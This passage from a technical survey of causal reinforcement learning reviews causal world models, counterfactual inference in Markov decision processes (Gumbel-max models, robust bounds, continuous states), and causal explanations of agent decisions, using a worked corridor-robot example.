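A mistake in the causal graph can persist even when the agent keeps collecting real data. The StarCraft graph had no edge from workers to money. In rollouts from such a model, building workers costs money and never raises income, so the policy is unlikely to learn to build them. If the agent then builds few workers, it may never collect the data needed to discover the missing edge.

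### Yu and colleagues' test of the cost

Yu and colleagues wanted to know how much performance they would lose by making the model explainable. They expected no gain over dense models, and they didn't test generalisation to changed environments. Their four tasks were Cartpole, StarCraft, and two versions of Lunar Lander, one with a choice of engines and one with continuous throttles. The states had four to seven variables.

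They compared the causal model with three alternatives: an ordinary dense network, PPO without any model, and a "full" model with the same attention-based networks but every possible edge. Only the comparison with the full model isolates the effect of the causal graph, since the ordinary dense network also has a different architecture.

The causal model's learning curves were very close to those of both dense models in all four tasks. The model-based methods learned faster than PPO alone in Cartpole and the engine-choice version of Lunar Lander, and reached higher final returns in StarCraft. In the continuous-throttle version of Lunar Lander, all the methods reached similar returns, but the model-based ones learned more steadily.

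The sparse graph therefore reduced performance only slightly on these tasks. This is useful because the same model can then train the agent and explain its decisions. But the dense models also outperformed PPO, so the gains over PPO are evidence for using a model, not for making it causal.

### Causal model-based policy optimisation

Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, changed the environment after training. Their method, C-MBPO, adds a causal graph to model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It first infers the direct causes of the reward and of each variable in the next state, mainly with independence tests. It then fits an ensemble of networks to predict the reward and each variable from their causes, and generates short rollouts from real states. The policy learns from a mixture of real and imagined transitions early in training, and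 later from imagined ones alone. In Pearl's terms, the rollouts are interventional, although the paper calls them "counterfactual". The model samples new outcomes from its fitted distributions, whereas a counterfactual rollout would keep the noise from a particular past episode.

In the example, an agent pulls a lever to open a door and earns a reward when the door opens. A light comes on when the door is open, so the light predicts the reward without causing it. The simulated version has two state variables, X and Z. The agent's action moves X, the only state variable that affects the reward, and Z copies X with some noise. The reward at each step is 0.1 − 0.1X² plus noise, so a perfect policy would earn an average total of about 20 over a 200-step episode.

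Caron and colleagues trained SAC, MBPO and C-MBPO in this environment, then tested them over 100 episodes in each of three conditions:

- In the original environment, the average returns were 18.61 for SAC, 18.64 for MBPO and 19.06 for C-MBPO.
- With Z fixed at zero, as if the light had broken, SAC fell to 17.64 and MBPO to 16.96, while C-MBPO stayed at 19.05.
- With the light reversed, so that Z followed −X, SAC fell to 9.61 and MBPO to 1.30.

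MBPO did worse than SAC in both changed environments. Caron and colleagues explain that MBPO's reward model had also learned to rely on Z, so the imagined rollouts reinforced the mistake. A world model that has learned the wrong dependencies can thus make an agent more fragile.

MBPO and C-MBPO use the same algorithm to update the policy, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the graph. However, it is unclear how the graph helped. The policy in the paper's equations receives both X and Z. Even a correct causal model would generate values of Z that are correlated with X, so a policy trained on its rollouts could still depend on Z. Caron and colleagues don't say whether C-MBPO removes Z from the policy's inputs. If it does, that alone could explain the robustness. The environment also has only two state variables and no hidden confounders, so the graph was easy to find.

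### Dreamer and agents that build on it

Dreamer, whose third version Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, has no explicit causal graph. It learns its world model by reconstructing observations and trains its policy on imagined rollouts with an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the expected return. Because its hidden state is a learned representation, Dreamer can start from camera images, while Yu and colleagues' method needs a list of variables. However, nobody can look up in Dreamer's representation which variables a prediction depends on.

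Gao and colleagues introduced Causal Dreamer in 2025 for partially observed tasks, where the agent must remember the past but most of its observations are redundant. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method removes individual past observations and checks how much the predictions of the next state and reward change. A gate then keeps the useful observations and suppresses the rest, which shortens the history and makes predictions over several steps more accurate. For the corridor robot, the gate should keep an early skid and suppress a tenth image of the same wall.

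The deletion test measures how useful an observation is for prediction, although Gao and colleagues call this historical counterfactual reasoning. For example, a skid doesn't make the floor wet, but it would pass the test because it reveals that the floor is wet. Predictive usefulness is the right criterion for a memory, since an agent needs evidence about hidden causes as well as the causes themselves, but it doesn't identify the environment's causal graph. A comparison with plain Dreamer can't show whether any improvement comes from the deletion test or from simply having a gate. Showing that would require a comparison with a version that has the same gate but is trained without the test.

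Zhao and colleagues independently developed a method with almost the same name, CausalDreamer, for tasks in which actions take effect after random delays. It divides the observation into nodes, such as one for each joint of a robot, and learns how strongly each node should influence the others. It generally outperformed DreamerV3, SAC and a causal world model on simulated control tasks, and its performance fell much less than theirs when delays were added.

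The model uses these influences, which Zhao and colleagues call an implicit causal graph, when it corrects its state using a new observation. To predict ahead, it averages the nodes into a single summary and predicts every node from that. An imagined rollout has no new observations, so the graph helps set the starting state but isn't used in the imagined transitions. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that both the division into nodes and the exchange between them were crucial. This is better evidence that the structure helps than the comparison with DreamerV3, because DreamerV3 differs in many other ways, including how it handles delays.

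*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) presents STICA, which divides each image into objects. Its world model gives each object its own code, keeps a separate code for the unchanging background, and uses a Transformer to predict how the objects will change and interact. The "causality-aware" part is in the networks that choose actions and estimate returns. They give each object a score between 0 and 1 and multiply the attention it receives by that score.

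The scores reflect which objects are useful for choosing actions and predicting returns. Nishimoto and Matsubara state that they don't mean causality in the sense of causal inference, and the method doesn't test the scores by intervening on the objects.

They tested STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D environments in which an agent with a first-person view reaches target areas or presses buttons among other objects. Over three training runs per task, STICA's average return was 12.38 and DreamerV3's was 10.20. Splitting the tasks by type shows where the difference came from:

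| Average return | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with target areas | 15.7 | 16.1 | 13.2 |
| Four tasks with buttons | 9.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

TWM is an agent with a Transformer world model that doesn't separate objects. STICA's whole advantage over DreamerV3 came from the button tasks, where some of the obstacles move. This comparison can't isolate the effect of causal attention, because the two agents also differ in their world models and policy networks.

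Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of STICA on two of the button tasks to measure their separate effects. Removing the causal attention reduced performance substantially. The object-based world model with TWM's original policy and value networks was only marginally better than TWM. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the agent used the imagined states, not from a better model of how they change. Both tasks were of the type on which STICA did best, so the attention scores may help less on tasks with target areas, where DreamerV3 was slightly ahead.

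## Asking what would have happened under another action

A counterfactual question is about a trip that has already happened, whereas an imagined rollout draws new random numbers and so describes a trip that might happen. Suppose the corridor robot chose to drive fast without seeing the floor, and arrived late. Would it have been on time if it had driven slowly? The late arrival is evidence about the conditions on that particular trip, so the answer isn't simply 0.77, the general figure for slow trips.

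### Infer the noise, change the action, rerun the equations

An SCM answers such questions in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Use Bayes' rule to work out which values of the noise terms are likely, given what happened.
2. Replace the equation for the action with the alternative action, as for any intervention.
3. Run the equations again with the inferred noise.

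The corridor's first noise term decides whether the floor is wet. A fast trip is late with probability 0.9 on a wet floor and 0.1 on a dry one, so

P(wet | fast and late) = 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.794.

This starts from the overall 30% because the robot chose its speed without knowing whether the floor was wet. If an operator had been driving, the choice to go fast would have been evidence that the floor was dry, and the probability that it was wet would be only 0.325.

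The second step sets the speed to slow. The third step uses the noise in the equation for arrival, so the modeller's choice between separate and shared noise terms now matters.

When the two speeds have separate noise terms, the fast trip's failure gives no information about the slow trip's noise. The slow trip still succeeds with its usual probability on each floor, so its overall probability of success is 0.206 × 0.8 + 0.794 × 0.7 = 0.721.

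If the fast and slow trips share one noise term u₃, the late arrival narrows the range of values u₃ could have had. On a dry floor, a fast trip is late only if u₃ is at least 0.9. A slow trip would have been late too, because it needs u₃ below 0.8 to be on time. On a wet floor, the late arrival puts u₃ between 0.1 and 1. A slow trip is on time if u₃ is below 0.7, which has probability 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667. Given the late arrival, the floor was wet with probability 0.794, so the probability that a slow trip would have been on time is 0.794 × 0.667 = 0.529.

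Both models still predict the same result for every experiment, so more trips can't decide between them.

### How far the answer can vary

We can still work out the limits. For each floor condition, we need the probability that a trip would be late if fast and on time if slow. This can't be larger than either the probability of being late if fast or the probability of being on time if slow. It also can't be smaller than their sum minus 1, because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess.

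- On a dry floor, fast trips are late with probability 0.1 and slow ones on time with probability 0.8. The overlap is between 0 and 0.1.
- On a wet floor, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The overlap is between 0.6 and 0.7.

Weighting by the floor and dividing by 0.34, the overall chance that a fast trip is late, gives

lowest: (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.34 = 0.529

highest: (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.34 = 0.824.

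Shared noise gives the lowest value, and the model with reversed segments gives the highest:

| Noise for arrival | Slow on time, if the floor was dry | Slow on time, if the floor was wet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared term | 0 | 0.667 | 0.529 |
| Separate terms | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.721 |
| One term, reversed for slow | 1 | 0.778 | 0.824 |

So driving slowly would probably have worked, but no data on arrivals will justify a more exact figure. Including the floor in the model narrows the range considerably. With only the overall figures of 0.66 and 0.77, the same reasoning gives a range from 0.324 to 1.

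A planner usually has to predict the next trip, which is easier than working out what would have happened on the last one. If the robot must make another trip straight away on the same floor, a slow trip succeeds with probability 0.721, whichever noise model is right, because only the floor carries over and the new trip's noise is independent. This figure can be checked by sending the robot out slowly after each late fast trip. It matches the answer for separate noise terms because that model treats the imagined slow trip just like a new one. The robot therefore needs a counterfactual only to say whether its choice of speed made it late on that occasion, not to learn from its mistake about the floor.

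### Reusing real episodes to train a policy

The ambiguity also disappears when we average over all past trips. After a late fast trip, slow driving would have succeeded with probability 0.529 under shared noise and 0.721 under separate noise. After an on-time fast trip, the figures are 0.894 and 0.795. Since 34% of fast trips are late, the average is 0.77 under both models, the same as the ordinary effect of driving slowly. Buesing and colleagues prove in general that if the episodes come from the model, counterfactual answers averaged over them equal the result of the intervention.

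Counterfactually-guided policy search evaluates and trains policies using real episodes. It infers the scenario behind each logged episode and estimates how a different policy would have done in it, whereas a standard model-based method generates scenarios from scratch. With a perfect model, the two approaches give the same expected result. The counterfactual approach should do better when the agent has a good model of how actions work but a poor one of which situations occur.

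Their test has that form. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In their version, each tile appears empty with probability 0.9 at every step, whatever is on it, so the agent has to piece the level together over time. The moves are simple and deterministic, but realistic levels are hard to generate because a solvable level satisfies many constraints across the whole grid.

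A neural network trained to generate levels often produced unsolvable ones, and policies scored very differently on them than on real levels. When the network inferred the level from an episode of random play, estimates of the policies' scores improved as it received more steps and were accurate with all 50. Importance sampling, which reweights logged episodes by how likely the new policy was to produce them, had a relative error above 0.8 because a random player behaves very differently from a trained one.

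Training used one inferred level per logged episode, with ten new episodes simulated on each level. The resulting policy did better than policies trained on invented levels or on levels inferred only from the first observation. It also did better than a model-free method given the same amount of real data, but that comparison is uneven because the model-based methods had the true rules of the game.

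The network that inferred levels was also trained on examples that included the true hidden state, which a robot's logs wouldn't normally contain. Buesing and colleagues say that accurate inference of the noise is probably their most restrictive assumption. If the inference is wrong, the method may attribute a failure to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, and then overrate alternative actions.

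### The Gumbel-max rule

Sokoban's moves are deterministic, so there is no transition noise to make the answer ambiguous, and averaging would remove such ambiguity even if there were. The ambiguity remains for a question about one patient or one trip in a random environment. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) addresses such questions for transitions with any finite number of outcomes.

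They begin with an example of how arbitrary the answer can be. An action leads to one of four outcomes, and an alternative action changes the probabilities:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alternative ÷ action taken | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. In an SCM built from noise segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. If we put the segment for 4 before the segment for 3, the alternative action would have led to outcome 4. The first result is odd because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of outcome 2.

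Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the alternative action could have produced a different outcome j only if switching actions multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, the outcome must either stay at 2 or become 4.

The Gumbel-max rule is a way of generating outcomes that satisfies this condition:

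Y := the outcome j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Each uⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1, so every outcome gets its own noise term gⱼ. These terms follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes outcome j occur with probability exactly pⱼ. For a counterfactual, we keep noise values that are consistent with what happened, replace the old probabilities with the new ones, and see which outcome results. The simplest way to find consistent values is to draw many sets and discard those that don't produce the observed outcome. In the example, outcome 2 would still have occurred with probability 0.77, and outcome 4 would have occurred instead with probability 0.23.

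The rule therefore guarantees the correct transition probabilities and counterfactual stability. It is practical because it works with any already fitted discrete model.

The data don't support the Gumbel-max rule over other rules, though, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge. They prove that with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies an older condition called monotonicity, under which switching to an action with a better chance of success never turns a success into a failure. Applying monotonicity to arrival on each floor gives the shared-noise answer of 0.529, so the Gumbel-max rule gives the lowest possible value for the corridor. That value would be too low if fast trips usually fail by skidding and slow ones by meeting a crowd that a faster robot would have missed.

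Oberst and Sontag's experiment suggests a use for counterfactuals that doesn't depend on exact probabilities. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a nearly optimal treatment policy. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, fitted a model to the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that model. The new policy scored better than the original under importance sampling, ordinary simulation and counterfactual simulation, but performed worse in the true environment.

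The counterfactual runs were as optimistic as the other estimates, but each described an individual patient, so even a false one could help a reviewer find a problem with the model. In about 10% of the records, the patient died and the model implied that the new policy would most likely have saved them. A reviewer who checked one of these cases against the full chart would see that the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, a danger the model couldn't represent.

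Later work has used the rule to draw firmer conclusions. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) use it to assign responsibility among several agents, but they warn that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causes.

### Searching for a better sequence of actions

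An episode with many steps has many alternative action sequences. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) searches for the one with the best expected outcome among those that differ from the actual sequence in at most k actions.

They first use the Gumbel-max rule to compute counterfactual transition probabilities P̃ for each step of the episode. They then work backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. Then

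h(s, r, c) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c′) ], summing over every next state s′,

where c′ is c if a is the action actually taken at that step, and c − 1 if it is a change. When c is 0, only the actual action is allowed. The computation takes time proportional to n²mTk for n states, m actions and T steps, so it is fast for small problems. Because the counterfactual transitions are still uncertain, the result is a policy that can recommend different changes depending on how the imagined episode unfolds.

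Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The state was one of five levels of symptom severity, and the action was the theme of the weekly session, chosen from 11. Changing the theme of up to three sessions gave an expected improvement of more than 3% for only a fifth of patients, though for one patient it was 9.5%. The recommended changes mostly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, around the time the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard for someone with severe symptoms.

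That is one expert's opinion of one case, and there is little data behind it. With at most 20 sessions per patient, the data contain fewer than 1,460 transitions for 55 combinations of severity and theme, or about 26 each. Tsirtsis and colleagues also say that how useful the explanations are depends heavily on the causal model they chose. Even a correct result wouldn't show that the therapist made a mistake, since the best available action can turn out badly and look wrong in hindsight.

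### Bounds for whole decision processes

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) replaces the single assumed model with bounds like those for the corridor. In principle, we can find such bounds by listing every way the noise could determine the outcomes. Each entry specifies a next state for every state-action pair. We then give the entries probabilities that reproduce the known transition probabilities, and find the choices that minimize and maximize the counterfactual answer.

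The list has |S|^(|S| × |A|) entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The row of four squares with two actions has 4⁸ = 65,536 entries, and ten states with four actions give 10⁴⁰. Lally and colleagues prove that for an MDP without hidden confounders, explicit formulas can replace the search, which removes the need to build the list. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than using the Gumbel-max rule.

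Without further assumptions, the bounds are often useless because they can run from 0 to 1 for a single step, and the uncertainty grows over an episode. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and add a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity, which is different from the older condition of a similar name. It requires an outcome that occurred to be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it ordinarily is under the alternative action, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't to be no more likely.

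They motivate the second part with an example in which the Gumbel-max rule breaks it. From the actual state, outcomes 0, 1 and 2 had probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and outcome 1 occurred. From another state, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6:

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability from the other state | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual, no assumptions | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
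| Counterfactual, Gumbel-max | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual, stability and monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last row follows from the new condition. Neither outcome may become more likely, and the two probabilities must add up to 1, so neither can change. The example also shows that stability alone doesn't single out the Gumbel-max rule, because a model that gives 0.4 and 0.6 can satisfy stability too.

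The formulas give an interval for the probability of every counterfactual transition. Lally and colleagues compute the policy with the best worst-case reward by assuming at each step that each probability takes the least favourable value in its interval. In their tests, these policies were more robust to the choice of causal model than policies based on the Gumbel-max rule.

The abstract describes the bounds as covering all compatible causal models, but they cover only the models that satisfy the two added conditions. In the corridor, the first part of the monotonicity condition lowers the top of the range from 0.824 to 0.721, and stability then reduces the range to the single value 0.529. If fast and slow trips had separate noise, the true answer would be 0.721, the "robust" interval would not contain it, and no experiment on arrivals could reveal the error.

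A second problem is that the transition probabilities are themselves estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) starts from an interval for each transition probability and derives counterfactual bounds that hold for every MDP within those intervals. This is harder than inserting the extreme values into the earlier formulas, because the probabilities of an action's outcomes must still add up to 1.

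In the corridor, this second uncertainty is as important as the first. The estimate for fast trips on wet floors came from three successes in 30 trips, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. Without the two added conditions, this widens the range for the late trip from 0.529–0.824 to 0.446–0.969, even if every other figure is exact. Because the range now extends below 0.5, we can no longer be certain that driving slowly would probably have worked.

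The 2026 method also looks for the smallest set of action changes that would have achieved a desired result under every model it considers. Lally and colleagues give the example of a sepsis patient whose outcome would have been better with a different dose at one step, according to the best estimate of the probabilities. This change may not have been enough under other estimates that fit the data equally well. The method would then recommend further changes, or find that no set of the permitted size is sure to work.

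### Continuous states

Counterfactuals can be easier to compute when the state is continuous. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, assume that each next state corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. Observing the next state then reveals the noise, so the counterfactual has a single answer.

Suppose the corridor robot's travel time is an expected time plus a spread times u, where u follows a bell curve centred on zero. On a given floor, fast trips take 60 seconds on average with a spread of 10, and slow trips take 80 seconds with a spread of 4. A fast trip that took 75 seconds had u = 1.5, so at low speed, with the same u, it would have taken 80 + 4 × 1.5 = 86 seconds.

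Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that if each state variable has its own noise term in this way, any two such models with the same transition probabilities give the same counterfactuals. The result requires the noise to shift the variable in the same direction under every action. If slow trips took 80 − 4u seconds, their times would have the same distribution, but the counterfactual time would be 74 seconds. So the definite answer depends on an assumption much like shared noise in the discrete corridor, where a trip that has bad luck at one speed would also have it at the other.

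Searching for better sequences is harder when states are continuous, because almost every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With discrete states, different sequences often lead to the same state, and the backward calculation handles them together. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the continuous problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They use A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising sequences first. To guide it, they calculate an upper limit on the reward still achievable, assuming that similar patients who get the same treatment and have the same noise will develop similarly. For episodes of 12 steps with up to three changes, there were more than 3 million possible sequences, but the search took about as much work as checking 7,355.

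They applied it to hospital records of 15,992 patients treated for sepsis. Each action was one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the aim was to lower a standard score of organ failure. Changing up to three actions improved the score by a median of only 5%, which they interpret to mean that most treatment was close to optimal. The improvement was at least 15% for 176 patients, and they suggest that experts review those cases.

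All these figures are reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the patient's progress. But doctors also react to things that nobody writes down, as the operators reacted to the floor. If they gave higher doses to patients who looked worse than their recorded measurements indicated, the model would underestimate how much those doses help.

### Inferring mass and friction from video

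Li and colleagues apply the same three steps to video. Given a video of balls moving and colliding, their model predicts what would have happened if one ball had started elsewhere or been absent. In their version of a causal POMDP, the noise the model must infer is the constant hidden cause, such as the balls' masses and the friction between them.

The model works as follows:

1. An image network divides each frame into a fixed number of objects and turns each object into a short list of numbers.
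2. A recurrent network reads each object's list over the whole observed video. Its final memory serves as the estimate of that object's hidden properties.
3. The altered first frame goes through the same image network.
4. A graph neural network, which computes the influence of every object on every other, takes the altered objects and the estimated properties and predicts how each object will change. Repeating this step produces the alternative future.

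Training compares predictions with the true next states in this compressed form, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image. It also pushes apart the representations of unrelated scenes, because otherwise the network could predict perfectly by giving every scene the same representation.

Li and colleagues tested the model on CoPhy, a set of simulated scenes with two to six balls whose masses and friction vary. They used 700 pairs of videos for training and 300 for testing. Each pair shows an original scene and the same scene with a ball moved or removed. They ranked the true outcome and a set of other scenes by how close each was to the model's prediction. For every number of balls, the true outcome ranked closer with this model than with a conventional world model.

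The comparison favours their model because the conventional model received the first frames of the original and altered scenes, but not the rest of the original video. Masses and friction can't be seen in a still image, so it had no way to work them out. The result shows that watching the original scene helps to predict the altered one, but not that explicitly estimating hidden causes is better than giving an ordinary network the same video.

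They also tested whether the predictions help an agent act. In PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles, the agent places one object in a scene and then watches what happens. A typical goal is to make a green ball touch a blue one. After training on 70 tasks, each agent ranked the same 200 possible placements for each of 30 new tasks and had 50 attempts per task. The causal model solved more tasks than the conventional world model and needed fewer attempts. Both did better than an agent that predicted success directly from the image and the placement.

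Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the effects of changing the scene can be determined from data if some estimator converges to the true hidden cause. This assumes most of what needs proving, because the theorem includes no conditions under which the recurrent network would be such an estimator. They also define the estimator in the theorem as a function of the state at a single moment, although they explain in the same paper that mass and friction can't be determined from one moment. The working model avoids this contradiction because it takes the whole video as input.

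Training also depends on pairs of videos that share the same hidden properties and differ in one chosen respect. CoPhy generates these pairs with a simulator, which can rerun a scene exactly with one ball moved. A robot's ordinary logs contain only what happened. Someone could collect rough pairs in a laboratory by resetting the objects and moving one, because a ball keeps its mass between runs. That wouldn't work for the corridor robot's late trip, because nobody can put the same people back in the same places and send the robot through again slowly.

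## Explaining a decision from the causal model

Someone who sees the corridor robot moving slowly along an empty corridor may ask why it doesn't go faster. A causal model can answer in two ways. One method follows the arrows forward from the action to the rewards to explain what the action helps achieve. The other starts from the decision and looks for facts that would have changed it had they been different.

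### Following the chain from action to reward

Madumal and colleagues use the forward method to answer "Why?" and "Why not?" questions about single actions. Each arrow in their action influence model is labelled with an action. When their StarCraft agent builds a supply depot, for example, the search starts at the number of supply depots, the variable this action changes directly, and follows the arrows to the reward variables. The resulting causal chain runs from supply depots to army units, then to enemy units destroyed and enemy buildings destroyed.

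A complete explanation lists every variable on the chain with its current value. Because a long chain would overwhelm the reader, Madumal and colleagues also define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables, and the variables immediately before the rewards. This removes nothing in the supply depot example, where the army is the only variable in between, but it would reduce a single path of ten variables to three.

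The explanation for a "Why not?" question compares two sets of values. When the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks "why not build barracks?", the first set describes the current state, which includes 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. The second set is supposed to describe the best conditions for building barracks, and differs only in having 3 supply depots. A contrastive explanation reports only the differences, so it contrasts one supply depot with the desired three. A template turns this contrast into a sentence saying that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the figures 1 and 3.

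The example doesn't follow the written definition. Under the definition, variables that come before the alternative action keep their current values, and the equations predict the variables that come after it. Building barracks should therefore change the number of barracks, not the number of supply depots, but in the example the barracks stay at 2 and the supply depots rise to 3. Madumal and colleagues later say that the explanation needs the optimal value of the supply depot variable at that moment, so the 3 is best understood as a target.

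The method works best when different actions affect different variables. In the corridor, driving slowly and driving fast both affect arrival through the same arrow, so the chain gives "to arrive on time" as the reason for either speed. The chain also leaves out the floor, the reason for caution, because the floor isn't downstream of the action.

### Naming the action that comes next

People often explain an action by what it makes possible. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, the water freezes overnight, and a car slips on the ice and crashes. The storm enabled the slip, which caused the crash. Psychologists call this kind of sequence an opportunity chain. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) collected 240 explanations that people wrote about StarCraft agents. Many referred to a future action, so the researchers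 added this "distal" action to their own explanations.

The new method combines the causal graph with two models trained on the agent's recorded behaviour. The first is a decision tree that imitates the policy and has only as many leaves as there are actions, which keeps the explanations short. The second is a recurrent network that predicts the distal action from the preceding states and actions.

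To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method lists the variables on the tree's path to that choice. In one example, these are the army size (4) and the number of barracks (1). The method then drops any variable that isn't on the causal chain from supply depots to the rewards. This removes the number of barracks, so the explanation refers to the army size of 4 and the goal of destroying the enemy.

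To answer a "Why not?" question, the method moves a value just past one of the tree's thresholds and checks whether the tree's choice changes. In another example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot. Lowering the number of barracks to 1.99, just below a threshold of 2, makes the tree choose to build barracks instead. This contrast is more informative than the earlier one because it identifies a change that would alter the choice, at least in the tree.

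The distal action completes the explanation. When the agent trains a marine instead of building barracks, the explanation is that the army is below its optimal size of 18, so training a marine is more desirable because it enables an attack to destroy units and buildings. The figure of 18 is inconsistent with the accompanying calculation, which compares an army of 10 with one of 5.

"Enables" is also a stronger word than the method supports. The recurrent network learns which action tends to come next, and the method mentions that action only if it lies on the causal chain of the current one. An agent with ten units could probably attack without training another marine. The extra marine would make the attack stronger, but the fact that the agent tends to attack after training one doesn't show that the attack depended on it.

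### Chains over several steps

The graphs of Madumal and colleagues have no time steps and need a finite set of actions. Yu and colleagues remove both restrictions. Their attention weights give the relevant arrows for any action, including any throttle setting. They build a chain as follows:

1. Start from a state and an action, which can be the action that the agent took or an alternative.
2. Use the world model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely course of the next few steps. If the real course is on record, use that instead.
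3. Draw the variables for every step, with an arrow wherever a parent's weight under that step's action exceeds the threshold.
4. In the first step, remove the arrows into any variable that doesn't have the action as a parent, because the choice of action makes no difference to it.
5. Find every path from the starting state to the rewards that the user cares about.

In the StarCraft task, the agent earns a point for each marine. A four-step chain explains why it builds a supply depot. The depot lets the agent build barracks, which produce marines, and raises the limit on how many marines it can have. The chain also includes money, because every unit costs money.

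In the version of Lunar Lander with continuous throttles, the engines first change the craft's horizontal, vertical and rotational speeds, which then change its angle and its distance from the target. A chain that included all of the game's many kinds of reward would be hard to read, so Yu and colleagues show only the rewards for reducing the distance and the angle.

The second step can remove the reason for a decision. The corridor robot drives slowly because there is a 30% chance that the floor is wet. If we used this method to explain that choice, the simulated floor would be dry and the robot would arrive on time at either speed, because these are the most likely outcomes. The simulation would leave out the wet floor, and with it the reason for driving slowly. The method therefore suits decisions that depend on what usually happens better than precautions against something unlikely.

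### Explaining strategy instead of single actions

Zhang and colleagues argue that labelling arrows with actions is unhelpful in games where each player controls many units. Attacking units can do little except attack, so an arrow from them to the enemy base would be present whenever they were destroying the base, which anyone watching the game can already see. In CausalXRL, the arrows connect quantities that experts chose, such as the number of barracks or enemy heavy units, and carry no action labels.

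The method produces a global graph, which summarises the effects across all recorded episodes, and local graphs, which each estimate the effects in one situation and label each arrow with a strength. To build a local graph, the method gives the trained models the current values of all the variables and computes how much a change in each variable would affect each of the others. It decides which arrows to keep by the same 97.5% rule as for the global graph.

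In one MicroRTS position, blue is building barracks while red produces a heavy unit. The local graph has a path from blue barracks to blue ranged units, and from there to fewer red heavy units. It also shows that blue ranged and blue heavy units reduce each other's numbers. One expert initially found this loop confusing. The loop is consistent because each arrow represents an effect on the next change in a variable. It reflects a production choice, since resources spent on one type of unit are not available for the other. In the play that followed, a blue ranged unit did eliminate a red heavy unit.

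CausalXRL is the most useful of these methods for questions like "what is this player trying to do?" It does not directly answer "why did the agent take this action?" because an arrow between two unit counts may combine the effects of many simultaneous actions by both players. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues excluded methods based on the action influence model from their comparisons.

### Is this a counterfactual?

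Madumal and colleagues call their alternative set of values a counterfactual, but they fill in every variable from the current state instead of following Pearl's three steps. They say this makes the exogenous variables irrelevant, and they infer nothing about the noise in the case at hand. The comparison of one supply depot with three describes a state in which the agent would have had a reason to act differently, but it doesn't predict how this game would have gone if the agent had built barracks. The local graphs of CausalXRL also estimate average effects for a situation, without inferring the noise.

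An agent chooses before it knows how the noise will turn out, so an explanation of its choice doesn't need to infer the noise. The corridor robot drives slowly because its chance of arriving on time is 0.77 at low speed and 0.66 at high speed, and this remains the reason even if the trip goes badly. But if a user asks whether a trip that was late at high speed would have been on time at low speed, the probability ranges from 0.529 to 0.824 depending on the noise, and a chain can't narrow that range. The word "counterfactual" could lead a user to mistake an explanation of the robot's choice for an answer about what would have happened on a particular trip.

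### Does the chain match the agent's reasons?

A more serious objection is that a causal chain describes the environment, and the agent may have chosen the action for some other reason. If a manufacturer had limited a corridor robot to low speed, a causal model would still correctly show that driving slowly helps the robot arrive on time, but that would be a false explanation of why it drives slowly.

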